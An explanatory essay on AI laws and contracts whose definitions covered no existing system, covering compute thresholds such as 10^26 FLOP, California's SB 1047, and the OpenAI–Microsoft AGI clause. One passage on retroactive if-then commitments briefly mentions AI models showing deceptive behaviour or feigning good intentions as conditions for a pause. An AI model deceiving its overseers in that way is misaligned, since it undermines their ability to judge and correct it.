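# AI rules and contracts whose definitions cover no existing system

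## What it means for a rule to cover no existing system

Laws, contracts and company policies on advanced AI seldom apply to all AI. Each defines the systems or developers it covers, and sometimes a rule is in force when no existing system meets its definition. The legislature or company that adopted it may be planning sensibly for future systems, or may want to appear to regulate without restricting anyone. The text of the rule can look the same in both cases.

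### A line at 10^26 operations

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies building the most powerful AI models to report their plans, security measures and safety-test results to the US government. The Commerce Department was to decide which models were dangerous enough to count. Until it did, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model existed. The research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable publicly available model, was trained with about a fifth as many, as Henshall reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023).

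GPT-4 is a foundation model, which means it was trained on broad data and can be put to many different uses. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. According to Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, Biden's executive order set its threshold at 100 trillion trillion operations, while GPT-4's training was rumoured to have taken 20 trillion trillion.

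The headroom is the threshold divided by the largest existing value, here 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 5. Any figure above 1 means that no existing system exceeds the threshold. Epoch also found that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, a fivefold gap closes in about 2.3 doublings, or about fourteen months. The White House seems to have expected the gap to be short. According to Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing, an unnamed official said there that the threshold would miss current models and probably catch the next generation. If this account is right, the gap was deliberate.

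### Wording and membership

A definition's wording is fixed until someone amends it, but the set of things it covers, the regulated class, depends on what exists. A law on bridges longer than 200 kilometres would be clear but would apply to no existing bridge. An empty class is a regulated class with no existing member on the day of adoption. The trigger is the condition that brings the duties into force, here the crossing of 10^26.

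Most AI definitions narrow a broad class that plainly has members. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes as the parent class plus a threshold. Many foundation models exist, but whether any of them exceeds the threshold is a question of fact that can't be settled from the statute's text.

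Sometimes nobody can say with confidence whether a rule covers any existing system. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, listed as an open question whether the order covered any model then disclosed. This was hard to answer partly because the order had two definitions, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets side by side. One was a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which a developer could check against its own records. The other described models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Applying that description took judgement, and two informed people could disagree about whether GPT-4 met it. The order's reporting duty also fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so some companies could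 have something to report even if no existing model crossed the compute threshold.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that the British government's definition of frontier AI at first referred to "today's most advanced models" and later to "the most advanced models". Dropping "today's" changed the standard of comparison from the models of one date to a standard that moves as models improve.

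### Resource, capability and named concept

A definition by resource classifies a system by what went into it. Compute is the usual choice because developers can estimate it before training begins and others can, with some effort, check it. But compute is only a proxy for risk, since more compute tends to mean more capability, which can mean more risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

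A definition by capability covers models that can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through the production of a biological weapon. Finding out whether a given model can do it requires a test, called a capability evaluation. The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they managed to make and release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes substitutes, ranging from laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen to simple question-and-answer tests, which were the most common kind at the time. A low score on an easy test is decent evidence that a model lacks the capability, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the methods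 for measuring capabilities and risks as nascent.

The remaining kind of definition rests on a named concept, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). People commonly use the term for a system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but METR's *AGI* collects definitions that differ considerably. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 scale from Google DeepMind begins at "Emerging AGI", a level ChatGPT had already reached. Another definition requires $100 billion in profits, which ChatGPT would not have come close to meeting. In a contract that depends on AGI, as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft did, the term can therefore cover some existing systems or none, according to which definition the parties wrote down.

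### The choices that decide who is inside

Suppose a country has three models and a rule that covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on a biology test (out of 100) | Developer's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 | 70 | $2 billion |
| B | 2 × 10^25 | 80 | $300 million |
| C | 6 × 10^24 | 55 | $5 billion |

The rule covers A and B. Each of five small edits would leave it covering nothing.

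The drafters could replace the compute threshold with a score of 90 or more on the biology test. No model would then qualify, though B comes close. Real drafters have mostly chosen training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes attaches a duty to inference, the computing done when people use a finished model. That omission matters more as developers get better answers by letting models compute for longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against using head count, because some of the leading AI companies have few employees. It advises choosing a variable that matches the rule's purpose, so a rule about dangerous uses would start with tests for those uses.

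Drafters could keep compute as the measure and raise the threshold to 10^26 operations. The largest model is at 4 × 10^25, so the threshold would be 2.5 times higher and the rule would cover no existing model. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) compared the two thresholds by training cost. He wrote that very few US companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the European Union, which chose 10^25, would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

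Adding a condition can also leave a rule covering no model, though less visibly. If the rule kept its 10^25 threshold but added "and whose developer earns more than $3 billion a year", A and B would pass the compute test and C would pass the revenue test, but no model would pass both. With "or" instead of "and", the rule would cover all three. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, underwent a similar change. The version that the state senate passed in May covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as such a model would in 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the second branch and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations* notes that the cost floor made no difference at first, since any run that large would have cost more anyway. It would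 have begun to exclude models only as computing got cheaper.

If the rule applies only to models whose training starts after it takes effect, A and B are permanently exempt, which is known as grandfathering. Every fixed number also ties a definition to a date, because the number reflects the models of the year in which someone chose it. Some definitions avoid this by changing as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so it always covers at least the best current system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed compute figure. The definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

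Finally, the drafters can leave the wording about the models unchanged and change who formally determines whether a system is covered. If no duty begins until a board has declared a model covered, and the government has not yet appointed the board, then A and B meet the wording but no duty applies to them. Leaving the determination to developers is also risky. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let the regulated parties judge for themselves whether it applied to them. Almost none came forward, a result researchers called "null compliance". Timing also matters. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can measure capability only once there is a model to test, and public impact only after release. A duty about how to train a model is of little use if the determination comes after training is over.

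### Three histories that look alike

A reader who finds that a rule covers nothing today, or has never touched anyone, could be looking at any of three different histories.

A rule may cover no existing system when it is adopted but cover some later. In November 2023, no model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. By June 2025 only a handful had probably passed that mark, while at least 30 had passed 10^25, according to Epoch figures that Sexton cites. The official at the briefing was roughly right about the technology.

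In another kind of case, the definition still covers some systems, but no longer the ones its drafters had in mind. American export controls once defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to spare the domestic industry. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* judges the controls of the next several years "ineffective at best". Something similar can happen with training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the early focus on pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training, as a proxy that went wrong, because later training stages and the computing done at the time of use now matter more than they did. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's policy working group to expect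 such drift by default in any AI law that nobody updates.

The other rules were removed or rewritten before they applied to anyone. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so neither its broad definition nor its narrow one ever covered a model. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, although its 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

Telling these cases apart requires more than checking which systems the definition covers at one point in time. It requires the forecasts available to the drafters, the successive drafts, and the dates on which particular models met the definition. Even a clear sequence of events is limited evidence. The text of SB 1047 became narrower after objections, but that order does not show who asked for which words, or why.

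### The case for aiming only at future systems

The Carnegie paper, whose author helped develop "if-then commitments" in 2023, argues that they are easier to agree on before anyone is affected. Such a commitment requires stated protections to be in place if a model gains a stated dangerous capability. People who think the capability is close can sign because they expect real protections soon, and people who think it is decades off or will never come can sign because they expect to have to do little beyond some testing. A remark on the LessWrong page *On the Executive Order* makes a similar case for the 10^26 line, saying that it is easier to draw a line early and stick to it, and that a high number is fine for this purpose.

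Setting limits early may also make decisions more honest. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once a finished product is waiting for release. A limit fixed in advance leaves them less room to do so. They concede that it also tempts companies to estimate the risk as low.

A rule that starts above today's models puts no burden on them, so a small firm with a harmless product need not hire a compliance lawyer. Firms that expect to cross the line get time to prepare, and some evidence suggests they use it. The Carnegie paper quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that its security and testing teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have the next level of protections ready when its models required them. This is a company's account of its own conduct, but the hiring it describes is at least an expense incurred before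 the threshold was reached.

Banking regulators go further and keep a class empty as a deterrent. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, sorts the largest global banks into "buckets" by how much damage their failure would do, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital. Under the Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019), the top bucket carries a surcharge of 3.5% of risk-weighted assets and starts with no bank in it. The empty bucket is meant to discourage banks from becoming even more important to the system, according to BIS's *Global systemically important banks*. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add a new bucket above it, at 4.5%. The lower buckets contain banks, so supervisors already apply the same kind of rule every day. The 10^26 line, by contrast, had no occupied tier beneath it, and its drafters expected companies to cross it.

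### The case against

When a rule covers no existing system, the agency that enforces it gets no practice, because it receives no reports and no disputes reach a court that might settle what the words mean. The first real case is then also the first test of the procedure, and it concerns the most capable system anyone has built. The Carnegie paper acknowledges this weakness in its own proposal. It describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping", predicts that many current tests and protections will look ill-conceived within a year or two, and warns against assuming that the commitments will be ready if dangerous capabilities come quickly. A reader of the LessWrong post *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which backs commitments of this type, objects more bluntly that the plan amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

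Another worry is that people will move a rule's threshold when someone gets near it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the conditions for a pause that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as an AI that shows deceptive behaviour or feigns good intentions. Its author argues that models have since met or nearly met these conditions and that no pause followed. Nobody signed the conditions in 2020, so nobody broke a promise, but the exercise shows how readily people get used to things they would once have called alarming. A written trigger guards against that only if the people who wrote it don't change it.

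While a rule covers no existing system, the companies it could later cover can argue for a higher threshold or an extra condition, and the people it would protect have no incident to point to. Companies can also change what they do to stay outside the rule. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that a compute threshold could lead developers to aim for the same performance with less compute, especially if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. Large banks have made similar adjustments. In March 2024 global regulators proposed measures against "window-dressing", in which banks lowered their scores to stay out of a costlier bucket, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024). Those regulators had a decade of reports from the banks, which a regulator would lack if its rule had never covered any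 system.

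## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A private contract can also make rights depend on a system that nobody has built. From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had agreements under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would shrink once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Journalists called these terms the AGI clause. No OpenAI system counted as AGI when the parties signed, and OpenAI never declared that any of its systems did. Over those seven years, the parties changed who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI and what would happen if it had. According to press accounts, they also changed the definition of AGI.

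### The contract of 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its research needed expensive computing, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary whose investors could earn capped returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, with an option to invest a second billion. In exchange, it got a commercial licence and exclusive cloud computing rights, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit.

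OpenAI disclosed the limit on the licence in its announcement, writing that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison (2026) traces the public wording from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a suit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 charter.

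That sentence does not specify who decides whether AGI has been attained, but the accounts agree on this point. OpenAI stated in 2023, on a public page about its structure, that the nonprofit's board determined when the company had attained AGI, and that AGI fell outside its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, described the licence the same way. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* calls the board's authority "sole". OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to future models by its own decision. The licence stayed in force if the board decided that AGI had not arrived or never considered the question.

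OpenAI wanted the AGI clause because its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. It needed products to pay for research, but it did not want to sell any resulting AGI to one company. In a 2018 term sheet described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI warned investors that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation.

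Microsoft's reasons for accepting are less clear, but its internal emails give some idea. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected most of the money to come from sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If Microsoft thought AGI was remote and expected to earn its return from cloud sales before then, it would have given up little by agreeing to lose its rights to AGI.

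### Opposed incentives

The clause became more valuable to OpenAI and riskier for Microsoft as the technology improved. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could keep its newest models from Microsoft and look for better terms elsewhere. Microsoft was better off if nobody ever declared it. By early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and a January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire's report on the trial testimony of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

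OpenAI also had reason not to declare AGI, because doing so would have antagonised Microsoft. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing and further investment. Microsoft had also supplied 85% of the money that counted in votes on "Major Decisions", which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. The threat of declaring AGI was probably more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than a declaration would have been.

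### The profit test of 2023

When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a profit-based condition that later reports call "sufficient AGI". The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the new agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to the passage that Willison quotes, documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

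WIRED described the arrangement a little differently in June 2025. It reported that the board could still declare AGI by itself under the charter's definition, but that a separate finding of "sufficient AGI" needed Microsoft's approval. By this account, Microsoft had gained a say in the determination for the first time. The two reports agree on the profit test but leave some doubt about whether it replaced the 2019 definition or was added to it.

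Unlike the 2019 wording, a profit test allows a rough estimate of how far OpenAI was from meeting it. OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, reaching $100 billion would have taken fifty years at the 2023 rate and about five at the 2025 rate. But the test concerned the profit that systems were able to generate, so OpenAI might have tried to meet it with a forecast. OpenAI and Microsoft would then have had to agree on a new model's future profits, despite having opposite interests in the result.

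The $100 billion threshold may not have been fixed. A footnote in Microsoft's memo showed its return increasing by 20% a year from 2025. If the test was tied to the investors' entitlement, and every investor's entitlement grew at that rate, the threshold would have reached about $207 billion after four increases. The earning potential of OpenAI's systems would have had to grow by 20% a year to remain the same fraction of the threshold.

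Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could build a system that did most human jobs and still lose money because of competition, or earn $100 billion from a popular product that could not do those jobs. The test is easier to defend as protection for an investor. Microsoft had put in billions before OpenAI had much revenue, and Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Under the profit test, Microsoft could not lose the technology until the technology was capable of generating the agreed return.

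### The board that held the decision

As long as the board could declare AGI, its membership mattered to both companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a technology conference in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him on 17 November. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before Altman did. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

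In messages from those days, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Scott gave one candidate a "strong strong no". The 2026 trial revealed that Nadella had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had served on Amazon's board. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director.

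Microsoft, the company with the most to lose from an AGI declaration, therefore had some influence over the people who could make one. None of the messages GeekWire quotes is about AGI, and Nadella's stated objection was about competition. But an investor could prefer directors sympathetic to its business without mentioning the clause.

### The "Five Levels" paper

The clause became a public dispute in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed. *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, an OODA Loop summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, cites the Journal's sources as saying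 that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Futurism, writing about the same report, called his view "a startling vote of no confidence" from the head of a company so invested in AI. His scepticism may have been sincere, but it suited Microsoft, as Altman's confidence suited OpenAI. In a joint statement, the companies called the partnership productive and said they were optimistic about continuing it.

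WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not released an internal research paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out a scale for classifying AI systems by what they can do. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI held the paper back partly because of its relationship with Microsoft, since a published scale could complicate a later declaration of AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had withheld the ideas to protect the partnership and described the paper as an early attempt at terminology.

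The worry that WIRED's sources described is understandable, because the 2019 definition includes no tests and so left the board a lot of freedom. If OpenAI had published a five-level scale and placed its current models near the bottom, Microsoft could have cited the paper against a declaration of AGI a year later. A placement near the top might have made Microsoft fear that a declaration was coming. Both sides agree that the paper was not published, but the evidence about why comes from unnamed sources and a company's denial.

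### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, and Microsoft approved OpenAI's restructuring. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the changes but does not define AGI. OpenAI would still declare when AGI had been reached, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration.

OpenAI could therefore no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI on its own. Microsoft still had no stated power to begin the process, and the panel would have nothing to verify if OpenAI made no declaration. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* said that using outside experts made sense for such a vague term, especially when an announcement could move financial markets, and noted that Altman now called AGI "hugely overloaded". The companies did not disclose how they would choose the panel, and OpenAI declined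 to give The Verge any details. A panel of economists might interpret "economically valuable work" quite differently from a panel of machine-learning researchers.

The new terms also reduced the effect of a finding that AGI had arrived. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, still expected such a finding to cause major shifts in how the companies shared technology and revenue. That was accurate for revenue, but Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. The table compares these terms with the ones that replaced them six months later.

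| Term | October 2025, without AGI | October 2025, once AGI arrived | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Exclusive, through 2032 | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Through 2030 | End when the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue | End when the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | Through 2030 whatever happens, up to a total cap |
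| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers | Continues | Ends | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

OpenAI still had a lot to gain from a finding that it had reached AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, an April 2026 Ars Technica article, gives Microsoft's revenue share as 20%. If that share applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, it would come to more than $4 billion. After such a finding, Microsoft would lose those payments and its access to OpenAI's research methods, but it would keep its access to the models.

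One provision of the October agreement gave Microsoft a small reason to want AGI declared. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suggests that earlier terms had restricted this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". A declaration would apparently have lifted these limits.

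OpenAI and Microsoft described the limit as higher than the leading models of the time had reached, so it constrained no comparable model. They published no number. The phrase "size of systems" could also refer to the computers used for training, in which case the limit might apply to the size of a data centre rather than the total operations in a training run. An outsider could not have told whether Microsoft had crossed the limit.

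Ordinary commercial interests could explain why the limit was set that high. A lower limit would have stopped Microsoft from building competitive models with technology it had paid for, and no limit would have let it use OpenAI's methods to build something far larger than OpenAI had. If the limit was ten times the compute used to train the leading systems, and training compute kept doubling every six months, the pace Epoch had measured for the previous decade, models would have reached it in about twenty months.

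### "Unchanged", then gone

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding, including a planned $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their agreement still held. It included the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026).

The companies said in their statement that the definition of AGI had not changed, but neither had published it. They referred readers to the October announcement, which describes the panel but does not define AGI. The charter's wording was public, and the press had reported a profit test. According to The Information, that test depended on the maximum profits to which early investors were entitled, but the October restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the test was still in force, the companies must have either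 rewritten it or kept a limit that no longer matched what Microsoft could earn, and outsiders could not tell which from the statement.

The question lost most of its importance two months later. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises companies that buy Microsoft products, concluded that the condition was gone. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* reported that the companies had dropped the clause. Willison reached the same conclusion, but qualified it with "as far as I can tell".

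The conclusion that the panel has no work left is well supported for the money and for exclusivity, since neither now depends on AGI. But the October terms also gave the panel a role regarding research methods. The announcements do not mention research methods, so they alone do not establish that this role has ended.

The companies said the amendment, which removed the AGI clause before it had ever applied, would simplify their partnership and make it more predictable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes an exchange in which Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the ones it resold. OpenAI could now sell through Amazon and others, but it could no longer end its own payments to Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Those payments were instead capped at a total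 of $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

### Musk's argument that GPT-4 was already AGI

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court on 29 February 2024. He argued that the founders had agreed to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, that Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was AGI. If he was right, Microsoft was selling GPT-4 without a licence. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", and to rule the same of Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on.

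Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI came mostly from tests. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. He also cited Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to avoid the term, so its employees' use of it is some evidence for his claim. But they had also called the system incomplete, and the contract has no category for a partial AGI.

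Musk's complaint also alleged that after November 2023, Altman and Microsoft had picked directors without much expertise in AI, who would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI. He compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away. He made the allegation about the directors' selection "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The messages released in 2026 support part of this allegation, since they show that Microsoft's executives commented on candidates.

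The events of 2025 fit his theory less well. By then OpenAI's executives were reportedly close to declaring AGI, and Microsoft was trying to remove the clause, which it would hardly have needed to do if it controlled the board. The board never declared AGI, which fits his theory, but this is weak evidence of the directors' motives because directors who thought no model qualified would not have declared it either.

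OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told employees in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI. It could handle small tasks in many jobs, he wrote, but people still did vastly more of the economy's work. Altman had recently said he expected AGI in four or five years, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. Siegler, a technology writer, objected more to the forum than to the claim, and thought it "wild" that a jury that probably knew little about the technology might have to define AGI.

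No jury decided whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. Musk dropped his state case against OpenAI in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, the claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which depended on what OpenAI had done with its nonprofit assets. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The ruling did not address the merits. Even a verdict on the merits might have left GPT-4's status open, because a jury could have decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose without deciding what counted as AGI.

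In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) also described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or economically valuable work. Read literally, this would cover a chess program, but it was a passing description and had no contractual force.

### Did any model meet the 2019 definition?

The definition in the contract is short enough to apply word by word. Each part can make AGI harder or easier to reach.

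| Words in the contract | A demanding reading | A lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "a … system" | One model working alone | A model with its tools, or many copies working together |
| "highly autonomous" | Runs a project for weeks without direction | Completes a task after someone assigns it |
| "outperforms humans" | Does better than the best specialists | Does better than a typical worker |
| "most" | More than half of all occupations | More than half of the tasks in a selected group of jobs |
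| "economically valuable work" | All paid work, including physical work | Work done at a computer |

No model from 2019 comes close to qualifying under either column. OpenAI's best-known systems that year were GPT-2, which continued a piece of text, and a program that played the video game Dota 2. The Dota 2 program was autonomous and beat strong human players, but few people are paid to play the game. GPT-2 could write convincing paragraphs but could not do an ordinary job.

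GPT-4 is harder to rule out, but it still doesn't meet the definition. Musk claims in his complaint that it was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the contract requires *most* economically valuable *work*. Much of the complaint's argument depends on this difference, because a model can do well on a wide variety of tasks while doing badly on the majority. The exam results are also weak evidence, because the bar exam tests little of the client interviewing, fact-finding and months-long case management that a lawyer's job includes. GPT-4 also mostly responded to one request at a time, so it is hard to describe as highly autonomous.

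Autonomy is no longer the main obstacle for the leading models of 2026. They work as agents, planning and carrying out a series of steps toward a goal, and can complete long programming jobs with little help. Whether they meet the definition now depends mostly on what "most" and "work" mean. Suppose that 40% of a country's wages pay for work done entirely at a computer, and that a model outperforms people at 90% of that work. The model then outperforms people at 36% of all paid work, which is less than half. If "work" means only computer work, the figure is 90% and the model qualifies.

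The contract's wording favours the broader meaning of "work". Unlike many definitions of AGI, this one does not refer to cognitive tasks, and building, nursing and cooking are economically valuable. On that reading, the models of 2026 fall short, however well they write software. If "work" means only work that a computer program could possibly do, there is a serious argument that they qualify, particularly if the comparison is with typical workers. The contract also uses the singular "a system", where the charter uses "systems". This matters because several specialised models might together outperform people at most work when no single one does.

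The sentence The Verge quoted has no rule for choosing among these readings. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board made the determination and so chose the reading, though "sufficient AGI" also needed Microsoft's approval if WIRED's account is right. After that, OpenAI could choose a reading when it made a declaration, and the panel could reject that reading.

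## Compute thresholds set above the largest existing model

Nobody could have determined from the facts about a model whether it met the AGI clause. Legislators have mostly avoided that problem by regulating models according to training compute, which a developer can calculate from its own records. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no known model crossed until early 2025. Most later American laws and bills on advanced models have kept the same threshold.

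### Why legislators count operations

A developer calculates a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the time they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, one chip would take about 526,000 weeks to reach 10^26 operations, and roughly 10,000 chips would take a year. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed, so reaching 10^26 would take more chips or more time.

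A company has to arrange the hardware for such a large training run in advance, so it knows before training starts whether it will exceed the compute threshold. Outsiders can check too, since a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Test scores are available only once the model exists.

Compute also gives some indication of capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to do better at most tasks. The relationship is looser for any one task, as Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 1047, acknowledged in a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). This is a problem for a safety law, which is concerned with particular tasks such as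 helping someone make a weapon.

Compute is expensive, so a high threshold also excludes small firms without an explicit exemption. The committee's staff wrote that only a handful of organisations could reach 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to show regulators which models might pose large risks and to make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. Duties to notify the government and run tests suit both purposes. The protections a model needs should then depend on the test results, not the operation count. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to apply automatically above the threshold, provided that a developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. On this view, a model that crosses 10^26 operations is only a candidate for closer inspection, and staying below that number should not count as passing a safety test.

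In a 2024 critique, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. *Legal Considerations* adds a lawyer's concern that definitions built on proxies for other proxies easily stop matching their purpose. In their answer to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that the better measures are much harder to take and that some are available too late to serve as a first filter.

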